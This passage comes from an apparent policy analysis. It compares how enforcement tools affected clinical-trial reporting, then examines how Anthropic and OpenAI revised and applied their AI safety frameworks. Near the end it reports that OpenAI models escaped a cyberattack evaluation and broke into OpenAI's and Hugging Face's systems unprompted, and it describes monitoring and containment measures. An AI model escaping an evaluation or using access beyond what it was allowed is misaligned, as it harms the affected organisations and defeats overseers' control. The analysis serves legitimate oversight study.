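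The overall figure of 90% exaggerates the effect of the FDA's letters. The FDA wrote mostly to companies, which report more readily than universities anyway, and some recipients may already have been about to post their results. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that the letters came in two waves, one in 2013 and 2014 and another from 2020, so some recipients had seven years or more to comply.

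The speed of the responses is harder to explain without crediting the warning. If more than 90% of recipients responded, and half of those did so within three weeks, then roughly 45% of all recipients posted their results in that time. In the trial by Maruani and colleagues, only 13% of sponsors that received no email posted results over three months. If the warning made no difference, the companies must have been far more prompt than other sponsors and already about to report when the letter came.

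Maruani's email and the FDA's letter both told recipients that a particular trial had no results and that the law required them. The FDA also gave a date when it would check again and threatened fines or prosecution. It had never fined anyone, but recipients evidently took the threat seriously. The letters also worked without publicity, since the agency did not post them on its website until December 2023.

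A few recipients ignored the Pre-Notice and then received a formal Notice. Acceleron Pharma received a Pre-Notice in July 2020 and did nothing for nine months. It posted the results within a month of receiving the formal Notice, and so did the next two recipients. Comparing each recipient before and after the formal Notice rules out many differences between sponsors as explanations, although three cases are very few. The formal Notice was also public, and NIH marked Acceleron's registry entry with a violation, so either the publicity or the closer threat of a fine may have led recipients to post.

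Even stronger pressure would not make warnings work in every case. The FDA closed some cases without results because the company no longer existed. All the cases in this record also concern information missing from the registry, and the agency did not use the letters to challenge researchers who had reported an outcome other than the one they registered.

### Public naming

Online trackers let anyone see which sponsors are late in reporting trial results. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford built the EU Trials Tracker as part of *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*. The tracker ranks companies, universities and hospitals by the share of due trials they have reported, and updates as sponsors post results.

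The ranking showed universities far behind companies. Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used the data, and in October 2018 it criticised universities for leaving results unreported. In January 2019 its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to universities and health service trusts asking them to improve, and warned that he might call those that didn't to explain themselves in public. Many of the universities assigned staff to the problem and posted results that were years overdue.

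It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the tracker, because the ranking, the letters and the pressure from campaigners all came within a few months of each other and no group of universities escaped them. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the American tracker contributed to the rise in reporting under FDAAA. University managers may not notice a ranking until someone with authority draws attention to it.

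The universities seem to have improved mainly where they were being measured. The committee's campaign centred on the European register, and no member of parliament was asking about trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. That second registry therefore offers a rough test of whether the universities had changed their habits or only responded to the ranking. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, nearly two years after the committee's report, thirty leading British universities still had 1,468 overdue trials without results there. Only 26 of their trials had been reported in line with the World Health Organization's standards. Where the universities had posted results, they had taken an average of 981 days to do so.

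### Correction letters

COMPare sent five journals 58 letters about misreported outcomes, and the journals published 23 of them. A journal's response depended much more on its editors than on the errors in the paper.

According to COMPare's blog, in the first months the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 letters it received and *JAMA* rejected all 11. By late April 2016 *The Lancet* had published eight of 19, accepted three more and rejected two, and some of the remaining six had been pending for up to five months. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the letters it received as online comments, along with a long rebuttal. Of the five journals, only the *BMJ* responded promptly with a correction to a paper.

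*The Lancet* always printed a reply from the researchers beside each letter it published. When the Oxford team thought a reply misrepresented the facts, it sent a second letter, but the editors rejected all of these. Readers without hours to spend on the exchange had no easy way to tell who was right.

The one policy change came in May 2016, when *Annals* revised its requirements for sharing protocols after the team had criticized it for relying on ones that readers couldn't see. The letters probably contributed, since the change came soon after the criticism and dealt with the same problem. The new requirements make later switches easier to spot but don't prevent them.

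The project did not test whether researchers or journals behaved better afterwards. It had no comparison journals, and it stopped checking new trials after six weeks. A critic who can only write letters needs the editor to agree to publish them, and the editor has already approved the paper. The researchers the project criticized lost nothing by ignoring it.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

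Some journals offer Registered Reports, for which researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes to the plan before the study begins. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check the paper against the approved plan.

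This removes most of the reason to switch outcomes. A researcher with a disappointing primary outcome already has a publication, and might lose it by reporting something else. Reviewers also have the plan and a clear instruction to compare it with the paper, which the reviewers in PRE-REPORT didn't have.

Psychologists have used Registered Reports much more than medical researchers have. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

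Researchers choose whether to use the Registered Report format, so the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to prefer a journal that will publish a negative result. More than half of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and those supported their hypothesis less often than the rest. Even among the 30 that reported original research, only half supported their hypothesis.

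A short calculation shows that self-selection can't explain everything. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses in a field are true, that studies detect a true effect 90% of the time, and that they find a false one 5% of the time. The share of studies with a positive result is then

0.90 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*)

If every hypothesis were true and studies detected true effects 90% of the time, the positive rate would be 90%, which is below the 96% in ordinary papers. Most psychology studies are too small to detect true effects that often, so the real maximum is lower. Psychologists must therefore have been leaving out failed studies, adjusting their analyses or rewriting their hypotheses to fit the results. Under the same assumptions, a positive rate of 44% requires a little under half of the hypotheses to be true, which is believable for research on open questions.

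The format probably made reporting more honest, then, but the gap of 52 percentage points doesn't measure how much more. Some of the gap reflects the choice of hypotheses. It also combines two improvements, because a journal that has promised to publish can't reject a study for a negative result, and researchers have little to gain from disguising one. A count of positive results can't be used to separate the two improvements or to tell how closely researchers kept to their plans.

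### Missing results and switched outcomes

Checks have done more to get results posted than to get researchers to report the outcomes they registered. Reminders, warnings and withheld payments all seem to have brought in missing reports. Reviewers' data sheets and correction letters, both aimed at switched outcomes, had little measurable effect.

The two randomized trials are not precise enough on their own to show that the reminder email and the data sheet differ in effectiveness. The email raised posting by 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18, and the data sheet's effect on matching outcomes could have been anything up to a gain of 15 points.

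However, there are good reasons to expect a difference. A computer can detect an empty results page and send a message the same day. To find a switched outcome, someone has to read the plan and the paper, decide which version of the plan counts, and judge whether a change in wording changes the substance. The researchers may then dispute the finding, as many did with COMPare. An overdue result can also still be useful when posted years late, whereas correcting a switched outcome requires researchers to admit publicly that their paper misled readers.

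Comparing results posting with outcome switching is partly unfair because regulators and funders backed the duty to post results with legal and financial threats, while nobody lost money or a publication for switching an outcome. Switching may have persisted partly because no one with power over researchers tried hard to stop it. Registered Reports are the main case in which publication depends on keeping to the plan, and they have the most encouraging results of any method aimed at selective reporting.

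The table ranks the methods by how much they seem to have changed conduct, allowing for the quality of the evidence, so a large effect measured against a weak comparison can rank above a small effect from a randomized trial. The order of the first four is a matter of judgement.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Effect | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals refuse unregistered trials | Count before and after an abrupt rule change | 13,153 registered studies became 22,714 in five months | Missing registrations, but not late or vague ones |
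| Official warning from the regulator | 57 letters, no comparison group | More than 90% supplied the information, often within three weeks | Missing results |
| Funder holds back payment | One British programme, no comparison group | 98% of newer projects published or about to be | Missing reports |
| Journal accepts the plan before the results | 71 papers compared with 152 others, authors chose the format | 44% positive results instead of 96% | Unpublished failures and probably selective reporting |
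| Email about a legal duty | Randomized, 379 trials | 24% posted results instead of 14% | Missing results |
| Pre-filled results form, in economics | Randomized, 317 experiments | 6 points more results available, 2.5 of them new | Missing or hard-to-find results |
| Public ranking with political pressure | British universities before and after, no comparison group | Many overdue results posted, size of the effect unclear | Missing results on the register being watched |
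| Correction letters | 58 letters, no comparison group | 23 published, eight teams acknowledged a discrepancy | A few papers and one journal's protocol policy |
| Individual report cards | 155 trials before and after | Links added for six trials, results posted for one | Almost nothing |
| Registry data sheet for reviewers | Randomized, 13 journals and 419 manuscripts | No detectable change | Nothing measurable |

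## How AI developers have changed their published protocols

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise the replacement. The companies listed and explained most of their changes, which is more than most researchers do when they switch an outcome. But the companies loosened several important rules when their models were close to the thresholds, and left some changes out of their change logs.

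Readers who want to compare versions of a protocol depend on what the developer keeps. Anthropic links to its old versions from a single page and provides marked-up comparisons for some of them, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, its two biggest rewrites.

### Anthropic's early versions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. According to Williams and Freund, it told the public that it would not train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

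The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help with the defence. Version 2, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has eleven entries for version 2, which the company calls the most notable changes, but none of them covers the wider exception.

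Anthropic did explain another change in version 2. The company had specified in advance which tests it would use, but it now required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons to update a test, but the change gave the company more freedom to choose its evidence after seeing how a model performed.

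Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks without updating the policy, and omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show, as required, that a model would stay below the threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold. The company judged that none of the shortfalls had added much risk.

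Anthropic then relaxed some of the rules it had not met. It extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement for informal estimates, because nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. It also started to track gaps in its testing more systematically. Few of the researchers in the COMPare project were as open about their mistakes as Anthropic was. Still, when Anthropic found a rule hard to follow, it often changed the rule rather than its practice.

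### Changes before the stronger safeguards took effect

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. It changed the policy twice in the preceding weeks.

Version 2.1, dated March 31, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons, and split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to the changelog, the reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic's website summary of the "minor updates" mentions the new promise but not the commitment it replaced.

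Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, changed a footnote about who the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without protecting its models against theft by its most capable staff.

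The company said the main danger from weapons-related capabilities was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees had the skill to steal a model. With the automation of AI research, it worried mainly that its own models would sabotage its work, which could happen without a theft.

This argument is plausible, but it relies on no new evidence, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the company had found a mistake in the standard or had found the standard too difficult to meet. A marked-up copy at least lets readers see exactly what changed.

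### The end of the pause commitment

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

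Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold and the pause commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models need, including security roughly strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

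Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two cases, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safeguards before continuing.

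Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under version 2, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless, whereas it now starts with less demanding ones under version 3 and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind. In both cases, Anthropic also needs to know a good deal about its rivals' models, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

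Some parts of version 3.0 are stricter than before:

- Anthropic has to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.
- Its new Risk Reports have to cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks.
- If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report.
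- It has to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, though it need not delay a model to do so.

The revision also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's risk categories. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy doesn't explain why.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics such as Habryka and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken its word. Semafor reported that the company had "dropped its pledge" and quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Habryka remembered employees using the same image to reassure him.

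Anthropic's best defence is that the commitment was always conditional. Williams and Freund partly accept this, because the policy had always contained an exception. But they think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, that many people believed this, and that the company failed to correct them.

Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy, without claiming that the conditions for its exception had been met. It was anticipating a problem that it said had not yet arisen. The first version excused the company only in an emergency, so someone who trusted that version in 2023 had no reason to think ordinary competition would be enough to excuse it. The criticism is weaker for people who read version 2 closely, because that version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

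Of the three options they consider, Williams and Freund prefer the one the company chose, which was to drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. The company could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, but they had never thought this likely. It could also have kept the commitment and used the exception, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little to the risk already created by others.

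They still see drawbacks to the revision. They expect Anthropic would face less scrutiny for calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway than it would have faced for breaking a commitment to pause. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should push harder for regulation if competition is the real obstacle.

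### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside oversight. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose that it had redacted something from a public report, but it also entitled fewer employees to read the full text. Anthropic had promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promised them to at least 200 employees, because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

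Anthropic had particular trouble defining the AI research threshold. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 the company chose the first, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

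Version 3.4 explains what doubling means. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. Twice the normal rate would mean two years of progress in one, or

9 × 9 = 81

times as effective. The company compares this with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

Version 3.4 also clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI researchers brought it back up to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, but the overall rate would be no faster than before. This would not count as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses the threshold. A model could still cross the threshold if it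 could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

Anthropic explained this by saying that it wants to detect the start of runaway progress rather than a steady trend. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The current definition is much clearer than the one in version 3.0. It also sets a threshold that is far harder to reach than the old one of automating an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic was struggling to rule out in February.

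Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 applied to models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the weapon has only had to be about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary skills. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach and the second makes it harder, so it is hard to say whether a model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

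### OpenAI's rule for releasing a model

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI would determine this score by testing the model for dangerous capabilities a second time, with its safeguards in place.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to release a model with "high" capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, judges whether the safeguards meet this standard, and the leaders make the final decision. The leaders also made the final decision under the old framework, subject to the board, but they could then compare the model's score with the framework's rule for release.

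OpenAI called the old method "flawed", and its objection was sound. Some safeguards, such as watching for suspicious users and banning them or offering the model only to trusted customers, do not change how the model performs on a test, so a second round of capability tests would miss much of the protection they provide. Under the new framework, OpenAI lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and assesses how well each safeguard works.

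Outsiders could have compared a published score with "medium", but they have no similar way to check whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had introduced "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary AI Lab Watch published soon afterwards, found the new document clearly better organised and praised it for covering the danger of misbehaving models inside the company. It also criticised OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

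OpenAI changed the rule shortly before the old version would have mattered. In April 2025 it still considered its models too weak to pose severe risks, but it later said they were approaching the "high" threshold for biology in June.

OpenAI also narrowed the list of capabilities that could stop a release. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with little human help would have counted as "critical", and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. In 2025, the company moved this ability to a list of research subjects with no threshold, because it thought the danger was not yet well enough understood. It dropped persuasion altogether. It said that society had to deal with most of the problem and that the harm didn't fit its new definition, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.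 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that this reasoning makes no sense for the 2023 "critical" level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The main text of the 2023 framework had no exception for what other companies did. In 2025 OpenAI added one for both "high" and "critical" capabilities, but described it in the change log as a way to "clarify" its approach. The company may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has created or released such a model without comparable ones. It must also:

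1. judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and
3. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter in some ways than the exception in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than that rival. If OpenAI keeps to its third condition, it can't weaken its safeguards to the level of its least careful competitor's. But OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition holds, and a small reduction in safeguards can nearly always look harmless compared with a rival's model that has none.

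### What OpenAI left out of its change log

The 2025 change log has twelve entries. In it, OpenAI discloses, for example, that it gave lower priority to the emergency drills it had planned to hold at least once a year. Several other changes can be found only by comparing the two documents.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its test results and safeguards, although it could decide how often. Under the 2025 version, it will involve outsiders in testing if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The new framework also omits the commitment to repeat tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI had planned to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse. It now plans to test versions that rarely refuse, and gives extra training as an example of what to do when it intends to release a model that anyone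 can modify. In the change log, OpenAI says only that it has provided "more detail" about drawing out a model's capabilities.

Not all the unlisted changes loosened the rules. In 2023 a model reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 it had to do this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems", so the level became easier to reach. OpenAI also made its vague threshold for help with weapons more precise by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can't fall below the threshold merely because other AI systems have become more useful.

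### A revision promised in advance

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule was provisional from the start, because the company also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that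 the model met the threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

OpenAI at least judged Astra by the published definition before changing that definition, which is the right order. However, the company will now write its rules for critical models while it has one it wants to release.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers have also revised their frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish the finished framework until August. A late framework does less harm than a broken safety rule, but a publication date is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep because it requires no difficult judgement about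 a model.

### Direction, timing and disclosure

The table covers the most important changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Near" means the company was within about three months of adopting the relevant safeguards, or had said it was close to a threshold or struggling to rule one out.

| Change | Direction | Timing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: wider exception for rivals' conduct | Looser | Before | Not in the changelog |
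| Anthropic, October 2024: no tests fixed in advance | Looser | Before | Explained |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Near | Explained in the changelog, omitted from the website summary |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes more insiders | Looser | Near | Explained |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no pause commitment | Looser | Near | Explained |
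| Anthropic, February 2026: reports on risky internal models | Stricter | Near | Explained |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026: new definitions of the AI research threshold | Clearer, and harder to reach | Near | Explained |
| OpenAI, April 2025: judgement of safeguards replaces the "medium" score | Looser | Near | Explained |
| OpenAI, April 2025: exception for rivals' conduct | Looser | Near | Listed as a clarification |
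| OpenAI, April 2025: outside checks become optional | Looser | Near | Not in the change log |
| OpenAI, April 2025: lower bar for "critical" cyberattacks | Stricter | Before | Not in the change log |
| OpenAI, April 2025: 2021 baseline for help with weapons | Clearer | Near | Not in the change log |

Both companies can reply that they always meant to revise these documents, which they called living documents. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure whether a model could help make a weapon, and a developer that kept using its first tests would now be measuring the wrong things. The companies also explained most of the changes in the table, whereas researchers who switch outcomes seldom disclose the switch.

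This is a good defence of changes to tests and definitions, but a weaker one of changes to what a company must do when a model reaches a threshold. The pause commitment mattered only if pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. Anthropic did learn something later, since by 2026 the regulation that might have bound its rivals looked much less likely. But a commitment does little to constrain a company that will drop it once it expects to lose from keeping it.

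The timing of the changes also makes them harder to trust. In a clinical trial, readers can usually accept a new primary outcome if researchers chose it before anyone knew how the treatment groups compared. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to change a rule before it knows that a model is close to the threshold. Of the eight changes marked simply as looser, only Anthropic's decision to stop specifying its tests in advance was both made that early and openly explained.

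Neither company has a rule that would prevent this. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't meet them, but it hasn't said the same about the policy itself. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. If a looser rule applied only to models whose training began after the rule was published, a developer could still correct mistakes in its policy but couldn't use an amendment to clear a model it had already tested.

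## What AI developers did when a model reached a published threshold

Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in August 2026, because each could not rule out that a new model had reached one of its published thresholds. OpenAI also held back some training. Critics say that in three other cases, OpenAI, Google and xAI released models without taking steps their own frameworks required.

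Readers can check an AI developer much as the COMPare team checked trials, by comparing the framework in force when a model reached a threshold with what the company did. This is harder than checking trials because many rules in safety frameworks have more than one plausible reading. The company also decides when its model has reached the threshold, and therefore when the rule starts to apply.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

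Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Its policy at the time required staff to make a case that a new model was far enough from each threshold. They could no longer make that case for the threshold on help with weapons, although they had not shown that the model had crossed it. The same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its older, weaker standard because staff could still make the case for that model.

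The new safeguards were meant to prevent misuse and theft. Anthropic used its classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it introduced more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to them.

Anthropic did what its policy required even though the evidence was inconclusive. The policy made this easier by putting the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic had promised to act only after showing that a model was dangerous, it could have released Claude Opus 4 under the old standard without breaking that promise.

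On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders its security had to stop. Anthropic met the security standard in force on May 22, but it is hard to tell whether it would have met the earlier version.

Anthropic later called this lack of strong evidence either way a "zone of ambiguity". A company's response to such ambiguity seems to depend on how much it would lose by being cautious. The ASL-3 safeguards were expensive and blocked some harmless requests, but Anthropic could keep selling its best model. Nine months later, when doubt about higher thresholds could have meant halting development, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

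### OpenAI's rule for critical models

OpenAI's Astra is the best test so far of a rule that could stop development. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks if it could either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It had put the standards for "high" models in an appendix but left those for "critical" models to be written later.

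The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, which is easier than making them work. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards in place while it developed such a model, and to add protections for any model it expected to reach the level. But OpenAI's leaders would decide what was adequate, and the company did not promise to publish the standard.

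A security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 complicated the test. Some of its models had escaped from an evaluation of their cyberattack abilities, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later explained that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not one of the models involved.

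Much of what followed concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the incident | Suspended research in which its strongest models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored it piece by piece | The Hugging Face incident |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be "critical", and paused any work on it that did not meet new security requirements | The framework |
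| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The incident, Astra and rapid progress in its research |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run for future versions of Astra | It had put new safety and security requirements in place |
| September 1 | Declared Astra "critical" and its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
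| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyberattack abilities limited to selected testers | The same tests and safeguards |

### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. In its notice of August 7, it said it was "pausing internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" the new requirements. Work that met them continued. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, while some training and testing went ahead.

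On the strictest reading of the framework, this was a breach, because OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had finished writing its security requirements. It had good reason from August 7 to think that Astra was "critical", and it was still working out those requirements that month.

On the most lenient reading, OpenAI complied fully, because the duty to halt began only when it declared Astra "critical" on September 1. By then it had chosen its safeguards and had them running. But on this reading, the rule could never force a company to halt, because the company could wait until its safeguards were in place before declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

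OpenAI's conduct fits a reading between these, in which its August requirements were the specified standard and any work that met them could proceed. This reading serves the rule's purpose, since the danger came from running a powerful model in a poorly secured place. OpenAI also went further than the wording in one respect, by keeping work on hold until the controls were operating. Even so, most people would not read "halt further development" this way.

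OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it declared Astra "critical". The public then learned on a single day that the model had reached the company's highest danger level and that the company considered it safe to release. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving that first warning. It had promised to publish its findings when it released a major model, but it announced its doubts about Astra the morning after forming them, almost four weeks before the release.

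OpenAI also declared that Astra had reached the threshold when the evidence was mixed. Its experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release 12 hours later. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully protected targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and none of the seven in the top category. OpenAI could have argued that two successes were not "many" systems, or that Irregular's results showed Astra was below the threshold, but it did neither. Karnofsky's worry about pressure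 to find models safe was not borne out in this case, perhaps because OpenAI had its safeguards nearly ready and the declaration no longer threatened the release.

### Separating the framework from the Hugging Face incident

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. However, the dates suggest that the framework did not prompt the pause. On August 18, OpenAI wrote about the pause as if it was already over. If it was, it began by about August 4, but the company did not conclude that Astra might be "critical" until the night of August 6.

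OpenAI's explanations varied slightly. It told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it said it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure". These statements are compatible if the incident prompted the pause and Astra's results prompted further measures. An unnamed source also told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how AI laboratories thought about safe development (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

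The framework's effect is clearest in the measures that applied specifically to Astra. OpenAI already monitored some of its training, and after the incident it expanded this to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its strongest models used tools. Once it decided that Astra might be "critical", it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools within the company. It also encrypted copies of the model and required each new version to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI presented these steps as consequences of the threshold, and the threshold was the reason it ran the tests that led to them, although a company could have taken the same steps without a framework.

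Governments seem to have played a smaller part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and no one has reported that a government ordered the delay. OpenAI may still have acted partly to avoid regulation, and its framework already had some legal force in California. The Midas Project later accused the company of breaking the law there with this release, but OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

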